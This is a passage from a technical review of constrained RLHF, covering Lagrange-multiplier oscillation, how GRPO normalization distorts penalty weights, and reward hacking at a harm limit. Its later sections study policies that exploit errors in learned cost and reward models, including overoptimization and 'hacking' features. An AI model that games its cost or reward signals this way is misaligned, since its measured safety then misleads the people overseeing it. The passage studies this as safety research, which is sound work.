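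The team also tried a fixed weight of 30 and an adjustable weight between 3 and 10. At 30, every plotted response fell on the safe side, including those to jailbreak prompts, but many had low helpfulness scores. With the adjustable weight, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. The team attributes this to the instability of adjustable weights, but the weight may have been too small, since it never went above 10. Testing a fixed weight of 10 would have distinguished between these explanations.

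### Solving for the multiplier before training

A third approach is to work out the correct multiplier in advance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the fact that RLHF with a KL term has a known best policy for every λ. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β·E_x[ log E_y[ exp((r − λ(c − d))/β) ] ]

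Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the starting model, r and c are the response's reward and cost, and β is the KL weight. Estimating the function requires only scored samples from the starting model, and because the function is convex, a computer can quickly find the λ that minimizes it. The developer then trains the model once on the reward r − λc, with λ fixed.

In the two-answer problem, this calculation gives the weight of 1.06 found earlier for β = 0.05 and a starting model that gives the risky answer 60% of the time. Since λ never changes during training, it cannot oscillate.

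The drawback is that the method has no way to correct mistakes. It assumes that training will reach the best policy in the formula, but Li and colleagues object that a large network may be unable to reach it. It also assumes accurate reward and cost models, and Huang and colleagues leave imperfect models to future work. When the KL term is weak, even small errors in λ matter, as in the two-answer problem, and D(λ) is harder to estimate. At β = 0.05, a response that scores 1 point higher counts e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as much, so a few rare samples can determine the estimate.

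A compromise is to use nested loops, training the policy almost to completion before each multiplier update. This corrects mistakes, but Li and colleagues point out that each adjustment then requires nearly a full training run.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids imperfect training by leaving the model unchanged. Its method, LARA, calculates the penalty weight λ* in advance, generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λ*c. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, smaller weights led to responses that exceeded the limit on harm, larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary, and the calculated weight fell at the boundary between them. This is good evidence that developers can calculate the right weight from learned scores. It doesn't show that a network trained with that weight would reach the same balance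 between helpfulness and harm, and generating several responses requires more computation for every answer.

### Other published multiplier curves

The clearest report of oscillation is *Safe RLHF-V*, in which Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. They found training in this setting highly unstable and warn that ordinary multiplier updates can make the model collapse, so they cap λ at a maximum value.

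In the run they plot, the starting model's cost was over the limit, and λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the cost came down. In the next phase, which they call the oscillation phase, λ, reward and cost all fluctuated, and the cost stayed close to the limit. Finally, the cost and reward settled and λ fell to zero.

The cap works by stopping the running total from growing while the policy catches up. In the running example, where the correct multiplier is 0.1, a cap of 0.15 has these effects:

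| | No cap | Cap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the cost first reaches the limit | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Multiplier at that moment | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Lowest cost afterwards | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The overshoot is less than a third as large, but the policy stays over the limit much longer. A cap below 0.1 would leave the policy over the limit permanently, so choosing the cap requires a rough estimate of λ*.

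The end of the run has two possible explanations. The model's best responses may have become safe anyway, in which case the limit would no longer matter and λ should fall to zero. But λ also falls towards zero in the overcautious part of every large oscillation, before harm returns, so the run may have stopped during one. The stable cost and reward favor the first explanation, and a longer run would have tested it.

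Ji and colleagues also provide good evidence for adjusting the weight despite these problems. On Qwen2-VL-7B, they compared fixed weights with adjustable ones that started from the same values. With adjustment, win rates for helpfulness and safety stayed around 70% whatever the starting value. With fixed weights, the results varied widely, and models trained with the most extreme weights produced gibberish.

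*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) applies a multiplier to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. In the published run, the multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is below it. The run started from a model already trained with a fixed weight of 2 and lasted only 20 steps of 16 examples each. That is too short to tell whether the single rise and fall was the start of a lasting oscillation or just a brief adjustment.

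In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model (70 million parameters) under a limit on harm. They updated the multiplier several times before each policy update and kept it within a fixed range. If the multiplier has time to reach its best value in that range, it goes to the maximum when the cost is over the limit and to zero when it is under. The method then becomes the fixed penalty of Pandit and colleagues, with the maximum multiplier as its weight, so a fast, capped multiplier should chatter rather than produce slow waves.

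Their convergence theorem requires the objective to be strongly concave in the adjustable weight λ. A standard Lagrangian is linear in λ, so it does not meet this condition. In the experiment, they plot the sum of the main cost and the weighted safety cost, and the sum falls during training. The plot is weak evidence about oscillation, because the sum can look steady while λ and the safety cost move in opposite directions.

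### How the evidence compares with robotics

| Work | Model size | What the training plot shows | Evidence of oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 7 billion | Multiplier and smoothed cost, first round only | Multiplier falls once the limit is met |
| *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* | 7 billion | Multiplier, 20 steps | One rise and one fall |
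| Ji and colleagues | 7 billion | Multiplier, reward and cost | A phase of fluctuation near the limit |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | Reward and cost | Poor final safety at deliberately large step sizes |
| Liu and colleagues | 70 million | Combined objective | None either way |

The evidence from language models is much weaker than the evidence from robots. Stooke and colleagues identified the cause of the oscillations in robots by recording the lag between the cost and the multiplier, varying the multiplier's speed, and removing the oscillations with damping. For language models, only Ji and colleagues describe fluctuations in the multiplier and the cost together, and they do not test whether one lags the other. Only Li and colleagues compare a damped multiplier with an undamped one, and only at a single, extreme setting.

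Oscillation may be milder in language models because the KL term damps it, the usual learning rates are small, and runs may be too short for several cycles. Teams also cap or slow the multiplier when training becomes unstable, which makes published runs a biased sample. A team that sees wild swings will usually change the settings and publish the run that worked. The warning about collapse from Ji and colleagues suggests that such failed runs exist.

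Multiplier oscillation is probably a real risk in language models, but nobody knows how common it is. Repeating a single 7-billion-parameter run at five or six multiplier step sizes, and recording the unsmoothed cost and the multiplier at every update, would provide much of the answer. If the swings became faster as the step size grew and the multiplier always lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, the explanation from robotics would apply to language models too.

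## Experiments on language models: how normalizing rewards changes the penalty

Some of the instability in a training run can come from the algorithm that updates the policy. Safe RLHF uses PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model will score, and reinforces responses that beat the prediction. Many developers now use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which needs no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, often 4 to 16, and GRPO scores each one against the others. If response i has score S_i, its *advantage* is

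A_i = (S_i − mean(S)) / std(S)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the divisor as a measure of disagreement. When answers are graded right or wrong, it is largest if half the group is right and zero if all the answers are right or all are wrong. With a single reward, dividing by it only changes how much each prompt counts. With a penalty, the score is S_i = r_i − λc_i, so the divisor depends on the multiplier λ.

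### A group of four responses

Suppose the model writes four responses with every combination of high or low reward and harmful or harmless content. A developer can sum reward and cost and then normalize, as standard GRPO does, or normalize each signal separately and then sum:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Sum first, λ = 1 | Sum first, λ = 4 | Normalize first, λ = 1 | Normalize first, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
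| A | 3 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −2 | −5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 3 |

A and C differ only in cost, and A and B differ only in reward. When λ rises from 1 to 4, summing before normalizing only doubles the gap between A and C, from 0.89 to 1.79. It also halves the gap between A and B, although the weight on reward has not changed, because the divisor grows from 1.12 to 2.24. Normalizing before summing quadruples the gap between A and C and leaves the gap between A and B unchanged.

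Shrinking the whole update as λ grows is not necessarily bad. Safe RLHF and the robot experiments of Stooke and colleagues do it deliberately, by dividing by 1 + λ. But GRPO's divisor depends on the prompt. If all four responses to a second prompt earn the same reward and two are harmful, the standard deviation of the sum is λ/2, so λ cancels. The harmful responses get an advantage of −1 and the harmless ones +1, whether λ is 4 or 0.01. If the developer normalizes first, these advantages are −λ and +λ.

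### How sensitive the update is to each weight

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out the general case for a reward R with weight λ_R and several costs C_k with multipliers λ_k. Let N_R be the change in parameters that would most directly raise the reward, estimated from the group, and N_k the change that would raise cost k. The Lagrangian update is D = λ_R·N_R − Σλ_k·N_k, and summing first divides it by σ_S, the standard deviation of the summed score. For a fixed group of responses, the update g = D/σ_S responds to a multiplier as follows:

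∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + D·Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S³

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost k. The second rescales the entire update, including the reward and every other cost, by an amount that depends on how the summed score and cost k vary together. In the four-response example at λ = 1, it shrinks the update at a rate of 20% per unit of λ. If the developer normalizes first, the second term disappears:

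∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_k

where σ_k is the standard deviation of cost k. This is the fix that Girgis and colleagues propose. They also scale all the weights to add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others in either version.

Summing the signals before normalizing multiplies each weight λ_k by σ_k/σ_S, compared with normalizing each signal first. A signal that varies a lot within the group therefore has more influence than its weight alone would give it.

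That comparison uses separate normalization as the standard. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) dispute this choice in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. They train a controller for hybrid trucks to balance six costs in proportions a user chooses. Summing the weighted costs before normalizing keeps those proportions within a group, because every cost is divided by the same number. Normalizing each cost before summing replaces its weight w_i with w_i/s_i, where s_i is the spread of cost i under the current policy, so the proportions drift as the policy changes.

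Both arguments are correct, and which matters more depends on where the weights come from. When a user chooses the weights, changing them is an error. A learned multiplier has no meaning of its own and adjusts until the cost meets the limit, so it can compensate for a change of scale. It cannot compensate for a scale that differs from prompt to prompt, and both methods have some of that problem. If four responses have costs of 0.010, 0.010, 0.012 and 0.012, normalizing first turns them into the same advantages as costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1. With a learned cost model, such small differences may be mostly noise. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make updates too large.

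### Gridworld and driving

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a 10-by-10 gridworld. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It incurred one cost for stepping on lava, which covered a fifth of the tiles, and another for letting its battery run below 10%. The limit on each cost was 1%. Over five runs of 512,000 episodes, summing first kept both violation rates close to zero from early on, even though the multipliers stayed small. With the fix, violations rose to about the permitted 1%, and the agent learned more steadily and reached the goal more often.

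They also ran the gridworld with fixed weights. When the reward and costs were summed before normalizing, even a lava weight of 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely. With the fix, avoidance increased gradually with the weight. Because the weights did not change during training, multiplier cycling cannot explain the overcaution, which probably comes from the cancellation in the second prompt above. Early in training the agent rarely reaches the goal, so in many groups every episode earns zero reward. Only the costs vary in those groups, and the divisor scales them up to full strength however small their weight.

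The driving experiment shows the opposite error. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned four-second trajectories for the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, whose score averages progress, comfort and similar measures. The score drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. The team set a 1% limit on each of the first three violations, but not on running red lights, because the model almost never did.

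With summing before normalization, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1 during training, but compliance never reached 99%. The car kept making more progress along the route even though the weight on reward had fallen almost to zero. The same cancellation, with the roles reversed, could explain this. When all 16 plans in a group obey the rules, only the reward varies, and the divisor cancels its small weight. With the fix, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, collisions became more common, and the multipliers shifted weight to preventing them.

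| Training method | Score, 450 real scenes | Score, 5,462 synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, reward zero on any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO, reward zero on any violation | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| GRPO with multipliers, sum first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO with multipliers, normalize first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.737 | 0.536 |

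The fix's first-stage gain of 0.031 is small given 450 scenes and one reported result per method. The second-stage gain of 0.080 is more convincing. Second-stage scenes start the car in a bad position or heading, and summing first did slightly worse on them than no reinforcement learning. Neither version met the limits on test scenes. On the real test scenes, 92.8% of plans stayed in the drivable area with the fix and 88.7% without it.

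### Rewards that vanish on violation

Using the benchmark score itself as the reward gave the worst constrained results in the table. It made the GRPO model less safe than it was at the start. Progress rose from 0.836 to 0.944, but the share of real scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. This happened even though the reward looks like the strictest possible safety rule, since any violation forfeits all of it. Some developers of deployed models use similar multiplicative rewards.

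Such a reward gives no partial credit, so a plan that breaks one rule scores the same as one that breaks all four. If every plan in a group breaks some rule, the group provides no training signal. PPO also did worse with this reward, so GRPO's divisor can't be the main cause of the drop.

A milder version can work well. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems within a length limit, and it quickly learned to give shorter but less accurate answers. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With their training method, accuracy on a hard competition benchmark rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition withholds only the length reward, which is the easier one to get. The model still receives a separate reward for correctness, so it can learn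 to satisfy the condition, whereas the driving model had no separate signal for each rule.

### Grade-school math

In their last experiment, Girgis and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They rewarded short answers, subject to limits on how often an answer could be wrong, badly formatted or not an integer. They required the 7-billion-parameter model to answer correctly 95% of the time.

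| 7-billion-parameter model | Correct on test | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, sum first | 73.1% | 120 |
| Multipliers, normalize first | 88.7% | 257 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 328 |
| GDPO (fixed weights) | 76.8% | 127 |

Summing the rewards before normalizing them produced answers less than half as long as the fix did, and accuracy was 16 percentage points lower. The fix was also more accurate at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, by 7 and 5 points.

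PPO-Lagrangian is a useful comparison because it has the same constraints as GRPO but doesn't use a group divisor. At 7 billion parameters it was as accurate as the fixed version of GRPO, which suggests that the constrained problem itself did not limit the summed version's accuracy. But at the smaller sizes it got only 60% and 64% right, less than either version of GRPO, so avoiding the divisor does not guarantee a good result.

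The paper reports that the limits were met on the training problems and attributes the lower test results to a small shift in performance. A drop from 95% to 73% is not small, so either the summed version generalized unusually poorly or the paper's statement does not apply to it.

### Separate normalization without multipliers

Normalizing signals separately predates its use with multipliers. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if uncorrelated rewards are summed before normalization, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. A high-variance reward therefore dominates the advantage even if it is no more important than the others. If K uncorrelated rewards are normalized separately, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage.

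In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into accurate, easily readable Japanese. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and ordinary GRPO improved readability at the expense of accuracy. In one case the model rewrote an English passage in simpler English instead of translating it, and received a readability score of 0.99. An AI judge preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. When the two rewards were normalized separately, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

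GDPO normalizes each reward within its group, adds them with fixed weights, and then normalizes the total over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO discards information. In a group of two responses scored on two pass-or-fail tests, if one response fails both, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. In a math experiment, accuracy began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. The experiment used no multiplier, so this late decline, which could easily be mistaken for the start of an oscillation, had another cause.

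A developer could also drop the divisor, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. This preserves the Lagrangian exactly, but it also preserves every difference in scale between the rewards. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a task with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward from 0 to 1, the model got the format right 0% of the time. A learned multiplier might have fixed this by raising the weight on the format reward until the model produced the right format.

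Fixed weights remain hard to interpret even when rewards are normalized separately. In the length experiment, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. GDPO isn't reliably better. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math with a length limit. Average accuracy fell from 26% before training to 13% with GDPO, but rose to 39% with both plain separate normalization and summing the rewards before normalizing.

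### Harmful prompts and the limits of the explanation

Gridworlds, driving and arithmetic involve no harmful content, so the three experiments do not directly show what happens in safety training of a chat model. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, November 2026) filled part of this gap with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. On harmful prompts, the reward and the cost both came from p, the estimated probability that a response gives real help with the harmful request. The summed score is 1 − (1 + λ)p, so normalization cancels the factor 1 + λ completely.

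The training results matched the algebra's predictions. When summing came before normalizing, with a 10% limit on harm, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but estimated harm stayed at 15% to 21%. On 1,037 test prompts, 10.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without a limit. Normalizing first reduced this to 4.8%, and dropping the divisor reduced it to 6.1%, averaged over three runs each. These results depended on correcting the scoring model's estimates of both harm and refusal. Without correction, the scoring model overestimated the refusal rate on harmless requests by 16 percentage points. That error raised a second multiplier, which penalized refusals, and normalizing first then reduced harmful responses only to 7.6%.

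A canceled multiplier rises steadily while the cost hardly changes, which distinguishes it from oscillation or chattering. A developer who saw this pattern might conclude that the limit was infeasible, or raise the multiplier's step size, which would not help.

The divisor can therefore explain some multipliers that have no effect, some overcaution at small multipliers, and some of the noise in between. It cannot explain the oscillations that Stooke and colleagues measured in robots in 2020, four years before GRPO existed. It also doesn't explain every case in which one goal improves at the expense of another. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tried nine ways of combining accuracy, brevity and clarity, including a Lagrangian method. They used an older algorithm that does not normally divide by a group's standard deviation. On one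 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell under nearly all nine methods as the other two goals improved. On a newer model of similar size, most of the methods improved all three goals.

Training the same model with and without the divisor, at the same limit, would separate the two causes. If the multiplier still lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle without the divisor, the multiplier update is causing the oscillation.

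## Experiments on learned cost models: reward hacking at the limit

Reward hacking at the boundary can occur without oscillation. The multiplier can settle and the measured cost can stay exactly at the limit while the model being trained exploits errors in the cost model. Robot simulators measure the true cost, so the evidence has to come from experiments that use learned measures of harm and quality.

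### Why errors matter most at the limit

Under a binding limit, a policy gains nothing by being safer than the limit requires. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that, for training with a KL term, the best policy's average measured cost equals the limit if the best multiplier is above zero, since any slack could be used to gain more reward. That policy therefore meets the limit only if the cost model doesn't underestimate cost, on average, on the responses the policy now gives.

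That error need not be zero, even for a cost model that is right on average about the starting model. Suppose the starting model's true costs average 1.0, and each measured cost is the true cost plus independent noise with an average of zero. Suppose also that half the variance of the measured costs is noise. If costs and noise both follow normal distributions, a response with measured cost m has an expected true cost of

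1.0 + 0.5·(m − 1.0)

Responses measured at 0.5 therefore have an expected true cost of 0.75. They look 0.5 safer than average, but on average half of that difference is measurement error. Researchers sometimes call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The term comes up in a LessWrong discussion of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

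The problem gets worse when harm earns reward, as it can when a user asks for dangerous instructions and a fuller answer is more useful. Let each extra point of true cost earn one point of reward, let true costs and noise each have a variance of 0.5, and set the KL weight β to 1. The formula for the best policy under a KL term then gives:

change in average true cost = 0.5·(1 − λ)

change in average error = −0.5·λ

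The measured cost changes by the sum of the two, and λ has to bring it to the limit.

| Limit on measured cost | Multiplier λ | Average error | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

With a limit of 1.0, the measured cost stays at its starting value while the true cost rises by a quarter. With a limit of 0.5, the measured cost halves and the true cost does not change. To bring the true cost down to 0.5, the designer would have to set the limit at −0.5, which requires knowing how noisy the cost model is. A safety margin, such as the one a barrier creates, helps only as far as it covers the cost model's error.

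In every row the multiplier is constant and the policy is optimal, so there is no oscillation to damp. PID control or an augmented Lagrangian would reach the same policy more smoothly. Weakening the KL term makes the exploitation worse. With a limit of 1.0, halving the KL coefficient β raises the gap between true and measured cost from 0.25 to 0.5.

Real errors follow patterns, so independent noise is a mild case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different behaviors can receive the same score. The KL term keeps the model from moving far into unfamiliar text, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) observes that a small change can concentrate probability on an error close to the starting model.

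Wahi also notes that adding a constant to every score is harmless when the scores only rank responses, as a reward model's do. A cost model's scores are compared with a limit, so its zero point must be correct. If the model underestimates the cost of every response by 0.2, a policy whose measured cost is exactly at the limit is actually 0.2 over it.

### Allowing for sampling error

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the average cost can hide severe harms. If 99 of every 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0.

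HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that ends with a statistical safety test, addresses a different problem, that of unrepresentative samples. The test calculates an upper bound on the average:

sample average + t·s/√m

Here m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. The method returns the model only if this bound is within the limit. With the 4,000 responses used in one of the experiments, the example model would have a bound of about −0.39 and pass easily.

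During training, HC-RLHF uses a larger margin of K standard deviations, where K depends on the batch size. With the paper's settings and a batch of 64, K would be about 0.69. The bound for the example would then be 3.0, which would create a strong incentive to remove the very harmful responses. However, unusually safe responses also increase the standard deviation. At this value of K, making a response slightly more harmful would improve the objective if its cost were more than 1.45 standard deviations below average.

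The team tested the guarantee, which allowed a 10% chance of failure, with 30 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No run returned a model over the limit. If the runs were independent, that is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. In single runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

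These results all rely on the cost model that guided training. The team also omitted the training terms that Safe RLHF uses to set the cost model's zero point, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

In a more independent check on 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF's advantage in helpfulness was clearer, at 55 wins to 30.

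### A limit on the whole distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, deal with rare severe harms more directly. Their method, RAD, compares the costs of the new model and the starting model at every *quantile*, so that the worst 1% of responses from one are compared with the worst 1% from the other. If the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, it is at least as safe at every level of severity. Optimizing for this condition directly is difficult, so RAD uses a weaker one:

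∫ w(q)·max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is the weight on that quantile, and κ is the required improvement. Uniform weights count every response equally, while a CVaR weighting counts only a chosen share of the worst ones.

The total in this condition includes improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose every response from the starting model costs 0 and κ is 10, the value used in the experiments. A new model with a cost of −11 on 99% of responses and 100 on the rest would satisfy the equally weighted condition, with a total of 10.89, although its worst responses would be much more harmful than before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not guarantee improvement at every quantile, but they expect deteriorations to shrink toward zero as training converges.

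A 3-billion-parameter model was trained with several weightings. GPT-4o-mini, which had no role in training, then compared responses to prompts from HarmBench, a public set designed to elicit harmful behavior.

| Model | Safe responses, by the training cost model | HarmBench, against Safe RLHF: less harmful / tie / more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
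| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |

The CVaR version gained four percentage points over Safe RLHF according to the training cost model, but the independent judge found little difference, and the CVaR version's win rate varied by about eight points between runs. Power weighting, which gives gradually more weight to worse responses, had a clearer advantage.

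A limit on the tail of measured costs also misses harmful responses that the cost model badly underestimates, because their measured costs are too low to fall in the tail. Putting more weight on the tail therefore mainly reduces harms that the model already scores as costly.

### Stopping where the score becomes unreliable

A designer with some access to a better measure can find where the training score stops tracking it and set the limit there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question. The team judged overall quality by averaging six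 other text metrics.

When the researchers trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both and set the limits at its peak, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring both scores to equal their proxy points. An equality requirement needs a multiplier that can become negative to push down a score that is too high. Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier through a tanh function, which kept its effect between −1 and 1. For one-sided limits they used a sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1. They also kept the momentum of the multiplier updates low, because higher momentum kept the multipliers high for too long after the model had met a limit.

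Over five runs, the equality version and a version that required each score to be at least its proxy point both produced better text than PPO with tuned fixed weights. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower reduced final quality. The equality version also remained more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

Another version, the closest to safety training, maximized both rewards while keeping each below a limit set at its proxy point. The scores stayed below their limits on average, but quality was lower, and in one published run both the scores and the multipliers swung widely. The limits were sensible, so the optimizer was probably the problem.

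The team deliberately chose quality metrics that would eventually fall as the rewards rose, and it collected no human ratings. So the experiment shows that a well-placed limit helps when there is a turning point, but not how common turning points are. Finding one requires repeated access to the quality metrics. The team developed a search that saves computation by adjusting the limits within a single run, but it still needs that access.

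### A steady score with changing quality

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, later tested constrained PPO as a baseline on Alpaca-7B. They followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in which a "gold" reward model replaces human raters. Smaller proxy models learn from its labels, and training uses only a proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. In the Alpaca-7B tests, the gold model had 8 billion parameters and the three proxies had between 0.8 and 2.7 billion.

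Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Many policies can have the same proxy reward, so limiting it does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. The multiplier also made training less stable. Damping the multiplier would have addressed the instability but not the drift in gold reward.

To find where the proxy failed, the team separated responses by whether they contained a word or word fragment that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. The proxy and the gold model agreed on which of two responses was better 76% of the time when the responses contained no unsupported words or fragments, but only 58% of the time when they contained at least one. Guessing would give 50%. Responses with unsupported words or fragments became more common as training went on.

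The paper's method gives these unsupported choices the lowest possible value, which discourages the policy from making them. It achieved the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and both the proxy and gold rewards kept rising. A KL penalty failed at shorter distances from the starting model. Combining four reward models did not reliably prevent over-optimization either, since several models can make the same mistake.

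The method can't correct errors on familiar text, where the proxy still disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also acknowledges that labels may not match what people actually want, a source of error the gold-model design omits. This mismatch could matter a great deal for harm, because raters can miss dangerous details in a technical answer.

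### Bounded rewards and a limit on exploitation

Another approach is to make very high scores less valuable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the reward of a reference response and pass the difference through a sigmoid:

training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

The training reward cannot exceed 1. One more point of r raises it by about 0.25 when the response and the reference score equally, but by less than 0.01 when the response is already five points ahead.

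Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare it with the version before reinforcement learning. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the model trained on the ordinary reward only 0.1% of the time and the one trained on the sigmoid-bounded reward 71% of the time. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of 0%, perhaps because the average rises as the model exploits the score. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that much of its benefit comes from stabilizing PPO's critic.

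The experiments had no limit on harm. Bounding the reward should also help when there is one, because if harm earns less reward, training would push the model less toward exploiting the cost model's errors. Bounding the cost would limit how much very safe responses can offset harmful ones, but it would also give a catastrophic response hardly more cost than a moderately harmful one.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the exploitation itself. It compares a model's responses before and after RLHF and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks an internal signal into a small number of active features, then splits this reward into parts. Features that contribute unusually strongly on known examples of hacking form the "hacking" part. One of the paper's four repair methods retrains the model on the remaining reward, while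 an ordinary multiplier limits the hacking part, typically to 10–20% of its original level.

The paper reports that the features identify hacked responses with more than 90% precision, and that the repairs significantly reduce hacking while keeping the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. This is a promising use of a multiplier, but the limit applies to another learned measure, so training can exploit that measure's errors too. The method also needs examples of each kind of hacking. The paper's guarantee that hacking will stay under the limit applies once training converges, but training with an undamped multiplier may never converge.

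### Which results have an independent check

| Work | Measure used in training | Measure used in evaluation | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF, tests of the limit | Learned cost model | The same cost model | No |
| HC-RLHF, comparisons with Safe RLHF | Learned cost model | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Chittepu and colleagues, share of safe responses | Learned cost model | The same cost model | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues, HarmBench | Learned cost model | GPT-4o-mini | Yes |
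| Moskovitz and colleagues | Two text scores | Six other text metrics | Partly, since some also measure overlap in wording |
| Dai, Chen and colleagues | Proxy reward model | Gold reward model | Partly, since the proxy learned from its labels |
| Fu and colleagues | Learned reward model | DeepSeek-V3 | Yes |

Of the independent checks, only those by GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini on the first two methods measure harm. The others measure general quality, so they support the over-optimization explanation but don't show how severe over-optimization is at a limit on harm. AI judges may also share some of the cost model's errors.

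The two checks on harm cover only finished models. If people also rated policies saved at regular intervals while the limit is binding, the ratings would show whether harm rises during training even though the measured cost and the multiplier stay steady.

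## Reports from deployed models: what developers disclose about penalties

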